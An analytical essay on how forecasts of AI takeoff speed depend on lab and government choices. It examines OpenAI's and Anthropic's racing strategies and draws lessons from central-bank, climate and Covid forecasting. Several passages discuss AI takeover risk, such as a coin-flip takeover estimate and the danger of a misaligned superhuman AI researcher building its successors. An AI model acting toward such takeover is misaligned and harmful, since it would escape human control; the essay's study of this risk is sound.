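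A different defence is that extra chips would make takeoff start earlier and so give it more time to unfold. In another discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a commenter replied that this works only if the end date is fixed. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in August 2047, for example, an earlier start would mean a longer takeoff. But more chips would probably make takeoff end earlier too.

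Altman's own essay contains the best reply. He expected that developers would need to slow down together "at critical junctures", and that the most advanced projects might have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. His plan was to arrive early and then hold back. By 2026 OpenAI had started to do the second part. It had supported Amodei's call for pacing and paused its most advanced training run for two weeks.

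However, extra chips would cancel much of the time that pacing could gain. In the last row of the table, takeoff lasts 13 months at full speed. The AI Futures Project's compute floors, with an effective research share of 10%, would lengthen it to about 19 months. That is only about a month longer than the 18 months that developers would have had without hurrying.

Another weakness is that the word "timelines" is ambiguous, as one commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out. AGI could take ten years because researchers work on it throughout and find it hard, or because they stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Spare chips pile up mainly in the second case. He also noted that if AGI arrived very early, developers would still have plenty of room to raise their spending, which he would count as an overhang too.

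Altman's 2023 argument is sound if hurrying to build AI doesn't increase chip production, but he didn't state that condition. OpenAI has since tried to expand production, so the strategy as OpenAI has pursued it does rest on a forecast it would change. It is harder to say whether those efforts have made takeoff faster overall, because nobody knows how quickly computing power would have grown without them.

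### Learning from deployment

The same essay recommends releasing AI in steps. OpenAI planned to deploy each more powerful system and learn from its use, arguing that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because it would give people time to adapt and governments time to regulate. Altman thought progress might continue at the previous decade's rate for a long time, but he also expected that AI able to speed up its own development would change things "pretty quickly in the final stages".

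Releasing AI systems one at a time makes each step smaller than a single release after years of secret work. It also brings in revenue, which pays for chips and leads rivals to hurry to release systems of their own. The strategy could therefore shorten the gradual period it depends on.

One member of LessWrong thought that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had massively accelerated the race and made coordination harder. Revenue figures support part of this impression. The AI Futures Project compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that frontier companies' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, while AI's speed-up of research was at only 17%. One of the forecasters, commenting on the blog Second Thoughts, said that revenue had since passed the prediction.

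Companies say that revenue pays for progress. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic says American labs have "a colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing" that lets them make the investments they need. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that recent gains in capability have come alongside huge infusions of money and computing power, which may not continue.

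None of this separates the effect of releases from everything else that attracts investors. Gan's equations at least give a range of possible effects. Suppose that, with income from releases, computing power doubles every six months for the two years before AC and throughout takeoff, and that takeoff lasts 18 months. Without that income, takeoff would have lasted about 22 months if computing power had doubled every seven months, and 36 months if it had doubled every year. Releases might therefore have shortened takeoff by four months or by a year and a half, depending on a growth rate that nobody observed.

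OpenAI did consider the problem. Its March 2023 paper on GPT-4 describes asking forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the AI race. The forecasters expected that a further delay of six months and quieter publicity would slow it. This small policy-dependent forecast was useful because it concerned a choice that OpenAI was about to make.

Altman also wrote in the essay that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if releases were doing more harm than good, for instance by "accelerating an unsafe race". This is the strongest defence of the strategy, because it makes the recommendation depend on the effect in question. But Altman didn't say how OpenAI would measure the race or how much acceleration would be too much. Income from each release helped pay for the next model, so the company had a financial incentive to conclude that the limit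 was still some way off.

The defence based on learning has weakened. Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, and in 2023 public models were not far behind those. In the thezvi post on METR's report, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies' unreleased models are now more powerful than their public ones, and that the acceleration shows up only when the unreleased models are counted. If the biggest changes happen inside the companies, outsiders learn about them late, even though customers' money still speeds up those changes.

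Releasing AI in steps probably does shorten takeoff, so the charge is right on that point. But the size of the effect is unproven, and a company that kept its models secret might have produced a more sudden transition. OpenAI could answer the charge by publishing, before each major release, a forecast like the one it commissioned for GPT-4, along with the result that would make it delay the release.

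### Racing to keep a lead

Supporters of racing often argue that rivals will race anyway, so a country that holds back only gives up its lead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a more careful version of this argument. It forecasts that transformative AI will have arrived by 2028, and that if America and its allies act soon, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". It estimates that the current lead over China is at least several months.

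To get the longer lead, Anthropic recommends closing the loopholes through which Chinese labs obtain American chips. It also wants governments to stop those labs from distilling American models, which means training new models on their answers. Finally, it recommends that democracies adopt AI faster and sell American AI around the world.

In this paper, Anthropic's forecast for China depends on what American policymakers do. Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, policymakers tighten the controls and China gets that year's new capabilities only in 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, they don't, and Chinese models are a few months behind. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

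The paper has no such forecast for America. Anthropic attributes "a period of great acceleration" to growing computing power and to AI's help with research. American labs don't choose a slower pace in either version of 2028, although Anthropic is one of those labs. Gan's results show that a single lab can do little to slow its rivals, but the paper is addressed to policymakers who could slow all of them.

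The recommended actions would mostly make the forecast come true sooner, because faster adoption brings in revenue to buy chips. If the plan makes American AI advance faster, Anthropic's expectation of transformative AI by 2028 becomes more likely to be right.

Anthropic's best argument is that a long lead would reduce the pressure to race. Anthropic says that in a close race, companies would feel pushed to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. A lead of a year or two would give democracies time to set rules, and it might make China more willing to cooperate. If American labs then slowed down, takeoff would be slower than the paper implies, but the plan's supporters would not regret that.

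The lead makes it possible to slow down without falling behind. Anthropic cites a study estimating that with stricter controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With an advantage of that size, a leader in Gan's model can stay ahead while using only about 5% of its computing power for research.

But the lead doesn't make American labs slow down. In Gan's model, labs race for the commercial prize even when they have no foreign rival. In Anthropic's good version of 2028, a few American labs at the frontier are still releasing large advances, and the country's lead is still growing. The paper doesn't propose that anyone use the lead to slow down. Amodei proposed that four months later, when he asked the industry to pace the frontier. The paper makes a coherent plan only when combined with his request.

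The other gap is China's response. Anthropic considers whether export controls will push Chinese labs to find better algorithms, and replies that this research also needs chips. It doesn't consider whether an American drive for a commanding lead would make Beijing spend more, or make it less willing to join a slowdown that preserved that lead. If China responded with a crash programme, supporters of the plan would probably take that as proof that they had been right to race.

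Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more urgent version of the case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI by 2027 was quite plausible, and that automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He urged American labs to protect their secrets from China and expected the government to take charge of building AGI. Like Anthropic, he thought American policy could change how close China came to catching up. But he assumed that China would eventually make an all-out effort regardless, although an American government project on the scale he described would be one of the most likely causes of that effort.

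Aschenbrenner wanted America to be far enough ahead that it could give up some of its lead if safety research needed more time. Using the lead this way would lengthen takeoff when he expected it to be most dangerous, if the people in charge were willing to stop while ahead.

Neither plan would make its own forecast false, so neither undermines itself. But both might help cause the race they forecast, so a Chinese effort that follows an American one is poor evidence for the original premise. Racing could still be the right choice, because China might have raced just as hard without any encouragement.

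### The November forecast as advice

In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 post, Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and recommend a pause that would probably prevent one. This at first looks like the clearest case of a plan that would falsify its own forecast.

The forecast is consistent with the advice to pause because it is made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown." It describes what will happen if companies carry on, and the advice is to stop them. Without that condition, the forecast and the advice couldn't both be right. If an SAR were going to arrive in 2027 whatever anyone did, a pause would be pointless, and if a pause could prevent it, the forecast would be too confident.

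The group's reasons for a pause also depend on the condition. It says companies are not on track to align an SAR, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. It adds that if companies train an SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. These are all consequences of going ahead, so they would give nobody a reason to act if going ahead were inevitable.

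The AI Futures Project addresses people who could change the condition its forecast depends on. According to its blog, it published its proposals for pacing American companies on 5 August 2026, 11 days before its August forecast. On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In 2025 the group had described *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and said its goal was predictive accuracy. A forecast published with a recommendation has more need to state its condition than that scenario did.

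The forecast could be wrong even if the strategy is consistent with it. Mowshowitz, on TheZvi, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published research that same month using a measure similar to the main one in METR's report, and found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. If OpenAI's experience is more typical than Anthropic's, a pause in 2027 would come earlier than necessary, though the forecast, if true, would still justify it.

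Kokotajlo dropped the condition himself when he announced the post. He wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all" and that he was scared, sad and angry. His best defence is that a short announcement can't include every qualification, and that a slowdown was unlikely enough to make little difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that an SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown and no chance if there is one. If the chance of a slowdown is 15%, the overall chance is about 60%, so "likely" is still accurate.

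That defence works for a reader who cannot affect the outcome. But a senator could help make a slowdown more likely, and she would not learn this from an announcement that treats the explosion as settled.

News outlets repeated the forecast without its condition. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo's sentence but leaves out the condition and the pause he recommends. Its article ends by saying that "ready or not", we will soon find out whether the people with short timelines are right. That wording suits an earthquake better than an event that companies could postpone. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a story on the military news site Defense One, says that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The word "may" conveys uncertainty about the date, but not that the date depends on choices people could still make.

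A defence official who saw only such a headline might reasonably conclude that America should get there first. She might ask for more AI funding and oppose anything that slowed American labs. The forecast would then help cause the race it assumed, and a post written to argue for a pause would have strengthened the case against pausing. There is no evidence yet that officials have reacted this way, but millions of people read the group's earlier scenario, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

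Headlines can also make a revised forecast look like a broken promise. In January 2026, after the group moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, the Irish Examiner's headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* made it sound as though Kokotajlo controlled the schedule. The group had changed its dates because AI was progressing more slowly than in the scenario. The headline could have been the same if a pause had slowed AI, so readers could not have told from it whether the forecast was mistaken or the warning had worked.

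A forecaster can keep the condition in a public statement without weakening the alarm. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board speaking for himself, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, so stating the condition doesn't imply that restraint would solve the problem. He also thinks developers should probably slow down now.

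## How can forecasts be stated so that planners can use them safely?

Like takeoff forecasters, forecasters in some other fields predict outcomes that their readers can change. Central banks forecast inflation and then set the interest rates that help determine it. Climate scientists and epidemiologists project outcomes that governments may act to prevent. People have quoted forecasts from all three fields without their conditions, and forecasters in each have since changed how they publish.

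### Interest-rate paths

An inflation forecast needs an assumption about the central bank's interest rate, because higher rates eventually bring inflation down. The bank can assume that its rate will stay constant, follow the path financial markets expect, or follow the path the bank itself thinks likely. The Bank of England emphasised the constant rate until 2004 and then the market path. The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden publish their own paths.

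A central bank can base its forecast on a constant interest rate, which is simple but makes little sense when everyone expects the rate to change. It can instead use the path that markets expect, but it may not intend to follow that path. In November 2022 the Bank of England's rate was 3%, and traders expected it to reach about 5.25%. On that path the Bank projected a recession of about two years, with inflation near zero after three years. Its policymakers said they expected the rate to peak lower. The Bank also published a milder projection with the rate held at 3%, but newspapers reported that it was predicting the longest recession on record.

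The rate did reach 5.25% in 2023, and the recession that followed lasted two quarters. The condition about interest rates came true, so the forecaster can't use it to excuse the error.

A forecast based on a market path can also be "immediately out of date" on release, according to The Herald, because the Bank's report and rate decision can change what traders expect. An LSE blog post adds that markets have often been wrong about the Bank's rate, and argues for using the rate-setters' own expectations instead.

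After the forecasting failures of those years, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. According to Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data*, he recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios beside its central forecast, give the market-path forecast less prominence, and warn the public very clearly whenever its policymakers disagreed with the standard assumptions. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reports that he dismissed the worry that people would take a central bank's own rate path as a promise, though he didn't formally recommend publishing one.

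In April 2026 the Bank of England published only scenarios, with no central forecast. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets the Bank's interest rate, points out in his speech *Central reservations* that every conditional forecast is a "what-if" exercise. He attributes much of the peak error in the post-Covid inflation forecasts to energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and to other global factors. In the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), staff try to separate such errors from faults in their models. Takeoff forecasters could do the same if they recorded their assumptions about policy and computing power when they published.

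A leading lab could also copy the central banks that publish forecasts of their own interest rates, by announcing what share of its computing power it intends to use for research and how long it expects takeoff to last at that share. Central banks control the rate they forecast, but a lab controls only its own pace, so it would have to state its assumptions about rivals. Sarma and colleagues describe how chipmakers turned Moore's Law, at first an observation about the past, into a shared roadmap for investment. A published pace might coordinate AI labs in the same way, though whether that would help depends on the pace.

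### Emissions scenarios

Climate scientists can't predict emissions without predicting politics, so they project warming separately for each of several emissions scenarios. The highest of the four scenarios in the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), RCP8.5, assumed no climate policy and heavy use of coal.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that the emissions scenario RCP8.5 was designed to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, but that researchers, officials and journalists had treated it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen unless governments did more. The scenario required roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and implied nearly 5°C of warming by then, whereas the policies already in place pointed to about 3°C. Hausfather and Peters asked scientists to label it an unlikely worst case and to use more plausible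 scenarios alongside it.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied later that year that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. That match is weak evidence about which pathway emissions will follow to 2100, because the pathways had barely separated by 2020.

The "business as usual" assumption of no climate policy also went out of date. It was a reasonable default in 1990, but by 2020 many countries had adopted climate policies. The AI Futures Project's assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" could go out of date in the same way if labs begin to pause regularly.

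Scientists also disagree about whether scenarios should have probabilities. The IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 and gave none of them a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that officials need probabilities to weigh risks and would otherwise invent their own. Two of the scenarios' designers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, answered that the probability of a human choice isn't like the probability of a natural event, and that experts' guesses would give a false impression of precision.

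The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider, since many readers mistook the most extreme scenario for the most likely one. But his opponents also had a point, which forecasters can respect by stating conditional and unconditional forecasts separately. The United Nations Environment Programme's 2024 report on emissions projected about 3.1°C of warming under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carried out all their pledges for 2030, and 1.9°C if they also met their net-zero promises. A minister can see from these figures how much each set of promises would reduce warming without knowing how likely governments are to keep them.

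### The Imperial College projection

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Both figures assumed that governments imposed no controls and people didn't change their behaviour, a scenario the team called unlikely. The report also projected that isolating cases and shielding the elderly would roughly halve the deaths, and that stricter measures would cut them to tens of thousands or fewer in Britain.

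Britain locked down a week later. When Ferguson told a committee of MPs that deaths might now stay below 20,000, some commentators said he had abandoned his forecast. He explained that his assessment hadn't changed and that the lower figure assumed the new controls. People still cite the 510,000 as a failed prediction, though nobody can test it because its condition never held. The lower figure turned out to be too low, since British hospital deaths alone passed 20,000 in late April.

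The forecast of 2.2 million deaths assumed that governments would not act and, less obviously, that people would not change their behaviour. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that American consumers' visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and that legal restrictions explained only seven of those points. Subtracting deaths under lockdown from 2.2 million would therefore overstate how many lives the restrictions saved. Similarly, if frightened investors or employees would slow AI labs without regulation, comparing a takeoff forecast that assumes racing with one that assumes regulation would overstate the effect of regulation.

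British government modellers attached a note to their regular COVID-19 projections explaining that they showed only what would happen if current trends continued and were not predictions. In the United States, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to model the same set of scenarios, usually four at a time. When the teams' results differed, readers knew that the differences came from the models and not from assumptions about policy. Nobody has yet asked takeoff forecasters to do this, although their published forecasts rest on many different assumptions about racing.

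### The November forecast, rewritten

Lifland and colleagues stated a condition with their forecast for SAR but gave no forecasts for other policies. The table below shows how their forecast might look with the missing parts added. The two forecasts in the first row are theirs, and every other number is invented to illustrate the format.

| If this policy applies from January 2027 | SAR during 2027 | TED-AI before 2028 | Chance of the policy, as of November 2026 | Who can choose it |
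|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely | 35–65% | 80% | The leading labs and their governments, by carrying on |
| American labs may spend at most 10% of computing power on capabilities | 35% | 15% | 15% | The US government |
| All frontier developers pause for the year | 2% | 1% | 5% | The US and China together |

If we use 50% for the first row, the unconditional chance of TED-AI before 2028 is (0.80 × 50%) + (0.15 × 15%) + (0.05 × 1%), or about 42%. A saver could use that figure, but a senator should look at the conditional chances in each row.

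The table's notes should state that each forecast describes what a policy would cause if imposed now, not what tends to accompany it. They should also define "substantial", perhaps as halving the industry's research computing power for at least three months, so that readers can later tell which row applied. A pause by one lab belongs in the first row, because its rivals would still reach the milestones at nearly the same time.

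Forecasters should list their technical assumptions separately. Lifland and colleagues' simpler methods, for example, each rest on different assumptions. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives SAR by the end of 2027, while extending the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. A model by Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

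A headline also has to state the forecast's condition. The November post's title could have been "Without a slowdown, the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027", which is hardly longer than the original and no less alarming.

Machine-learning specialists who don't want to predict politics could leave the policy column blank or ask political forecasters to fill it in. Even a blank is better than an unstated assumption about policy. A harder problem is that publishing the column could affect the policies it describes. For example, a published 5% chance of a worldwide pause might discourage the officials who could arrange one. Dating each estimate helps a little, because it shows officials that the chance can change. The risk is also a good reason to print the chance of a policy separately from its effect, so that an unlikely policy doesn't look useless.

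### Trees, endings and leverage

Forecasters already have tools for parts of this. For a 2024 report on conditional trees, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events by a given year would most change their view of AI risk. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 if each event happened and if it didn't. For events due by 2030, the average question from the interviews was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Eight people is a small sample, however.

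The tree method picks out events that would change forecasters' minds, but planners can't choose many of these events, such as a serious accident. For takeoff, a better tree would branch first on an observation, such as whether evaluators find in mid-2027 that AI has tripled the pace of research at two labs, and then on a policy, such as a limit on research computing power. Comparing the policy branches after the same observation would remove some of the bias that arises when governments act mainly in cases where takeoff is fast.

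Scenarios with several endings, such as *AI 2027*, show the effect of policy well because they isolate one decision. But Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario as a whole their "best guess" and give neither ending a probability. If readers treat it as they treated RCP8.5, many will remember the more frightening ending as the prediction. Stating the probability of each ending would have helped.

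Researchers and donors must instead decide which possible future to prepare for. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, recommends weighting the probability of each timeline by the difference one could make if it came true. Forethought calls this difference leverage and estimates it for timelines in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

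For someone trying to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk they could achieve multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, one estimator valued a future without a takeover at 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and another at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Extreme concentration of power lowers the value for 2027, and the growing influence of authoritarian states lowers it for 2045. By these figures, people should focus on 2027 over 2035 only if they could reduce takeover risk by 29% to 54% more in the earlier case. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each date is. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start now probably could, but donors probably couldn't, because spending large sums well takes time.

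Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher could cut the risk by 1.5 points if the date is 2027 and by one point if it is 2035. Using the first estimator's values, her leverage is 0.315 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. She should prepare for the date with the higher product of probability and leverage, which is 2027 if its probability is above 46%. She thinks that if racing continues, there is a 55% chance that the date is 2027 and a 45% chance that it is 2035, so she should prepare for 2027. But if allowing for a slowdown lowers the chance of 2027 to 40%, the products become 0.126 for 2027 and 0.162 for 2035, and she should prepare for 2035. She would therefore choose the wrong project if she used the 55% forecast without its condition.

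Forethought stresses that these estimates are rough guesses, and that the ranking could easily have been different had they been made on another day. A bigger limitation is that the method takes the timeline as given. That suits a researcher, but a successful campaign for a pause would mainly move probability from one timeline to another, and leverage doesn't count that effect.

The reason a timeline is long also matters. Forethought expects a slower takeoff on longer timelines, partly because whatever makes progress difficult would both delay advanced AI and slow its takeoff. That reasoning holds if research turns out to be hard. If advanced AI arrives late because governments paused development while chip factories kept running, takeoff could be faster once the pause ended.

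### Plans that work under any forecast

Many strategists would rather not depend on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies that are worthwhile on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. The policies they consider worthwhile on any timeline include building government expertise and the capacity to test AI systems, monitoring trends, and setting up forums for international coordination. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planning for short timelines can also seem cheap, because a testing institute set up in the 2020s would still be useful if transformative AI arrived in 2050.

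Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this. Almost any precaution can look justified when compared with a catastrophe, and rules that come too early may favour large companies and deter research, with no way to measure how much was lost. They suggest choosing actions that do reasonably well across many futures.

A government can decide to hire evaluators without forecasting takeoff speed, but the largest decisions require a forecast. Suppose, with invented scores, that better evaluation gains 2 points whether takeoff is fast or slow, while a one-year pause gains 10 points if takeoff would otherwise be fast and loses 3 if it would be slow. The government should hire the evaluators in either case, but it should pause only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 3/13, or about 23%.

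A planner deciding whether to pause AI development needs a forecast of what would happen without a pause. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 30% chance if nobody pauses and no chance if someone does, and that a pause has a one-in-three chance of happening. The unconditional forecast of a fast takeoff is then 20%. If a minister thinks a 30% risk justifies a pause but a 20% risk doesn't, using the unconditional forecast would lead her to wrongly reject the pause.

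Some campaigners reply that a pause is good under any forecast because the danger is already too high. This is plausible for a worldwide pause that governments can keep up until researchers know how to make stronger AI safe, but much less plausible for one country acting alone. In Gan's model, the leader can stop for about a year before a rival catches up, so a government that pauses too early may have no lead left when it needs one. The case for racing also depends on forecasts, since hurrying to stay ahead is more tempting if a rival could win within two years than within twenty.

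Governments can reduce this dependence by adopting rules that restrict more when AI is advancing faster, such as the AI Futures Project's proposed lag on research models. A pause that begins at a set warning sign would also reduce it, but Sarma and colleagues are wary of making such a pause automatic and would use warning signs only to prompt a reassessment. AI systems have already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one of them changed policy dramatically. The significance of each threshold was hard to define beforehand and open to dispute afterward.

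Mowshowitz demands that a plan work if superintelligence comes in 2027 and still have a fallback if it comes later, which is a useful test. A four-year safety project with no early results fails the first half. An emergency American pause in 2027 could pass it, but would fail the second half if officials hadn't decided what to do if the year ran out before an agreement with China was ready. They could plan to follow the pause with compute floors, which would slow the labs less but could last longer. A plan that passes both halves can still undermine itself, for instance if officials intend to lift the floors as soon as takeoff looks slow.
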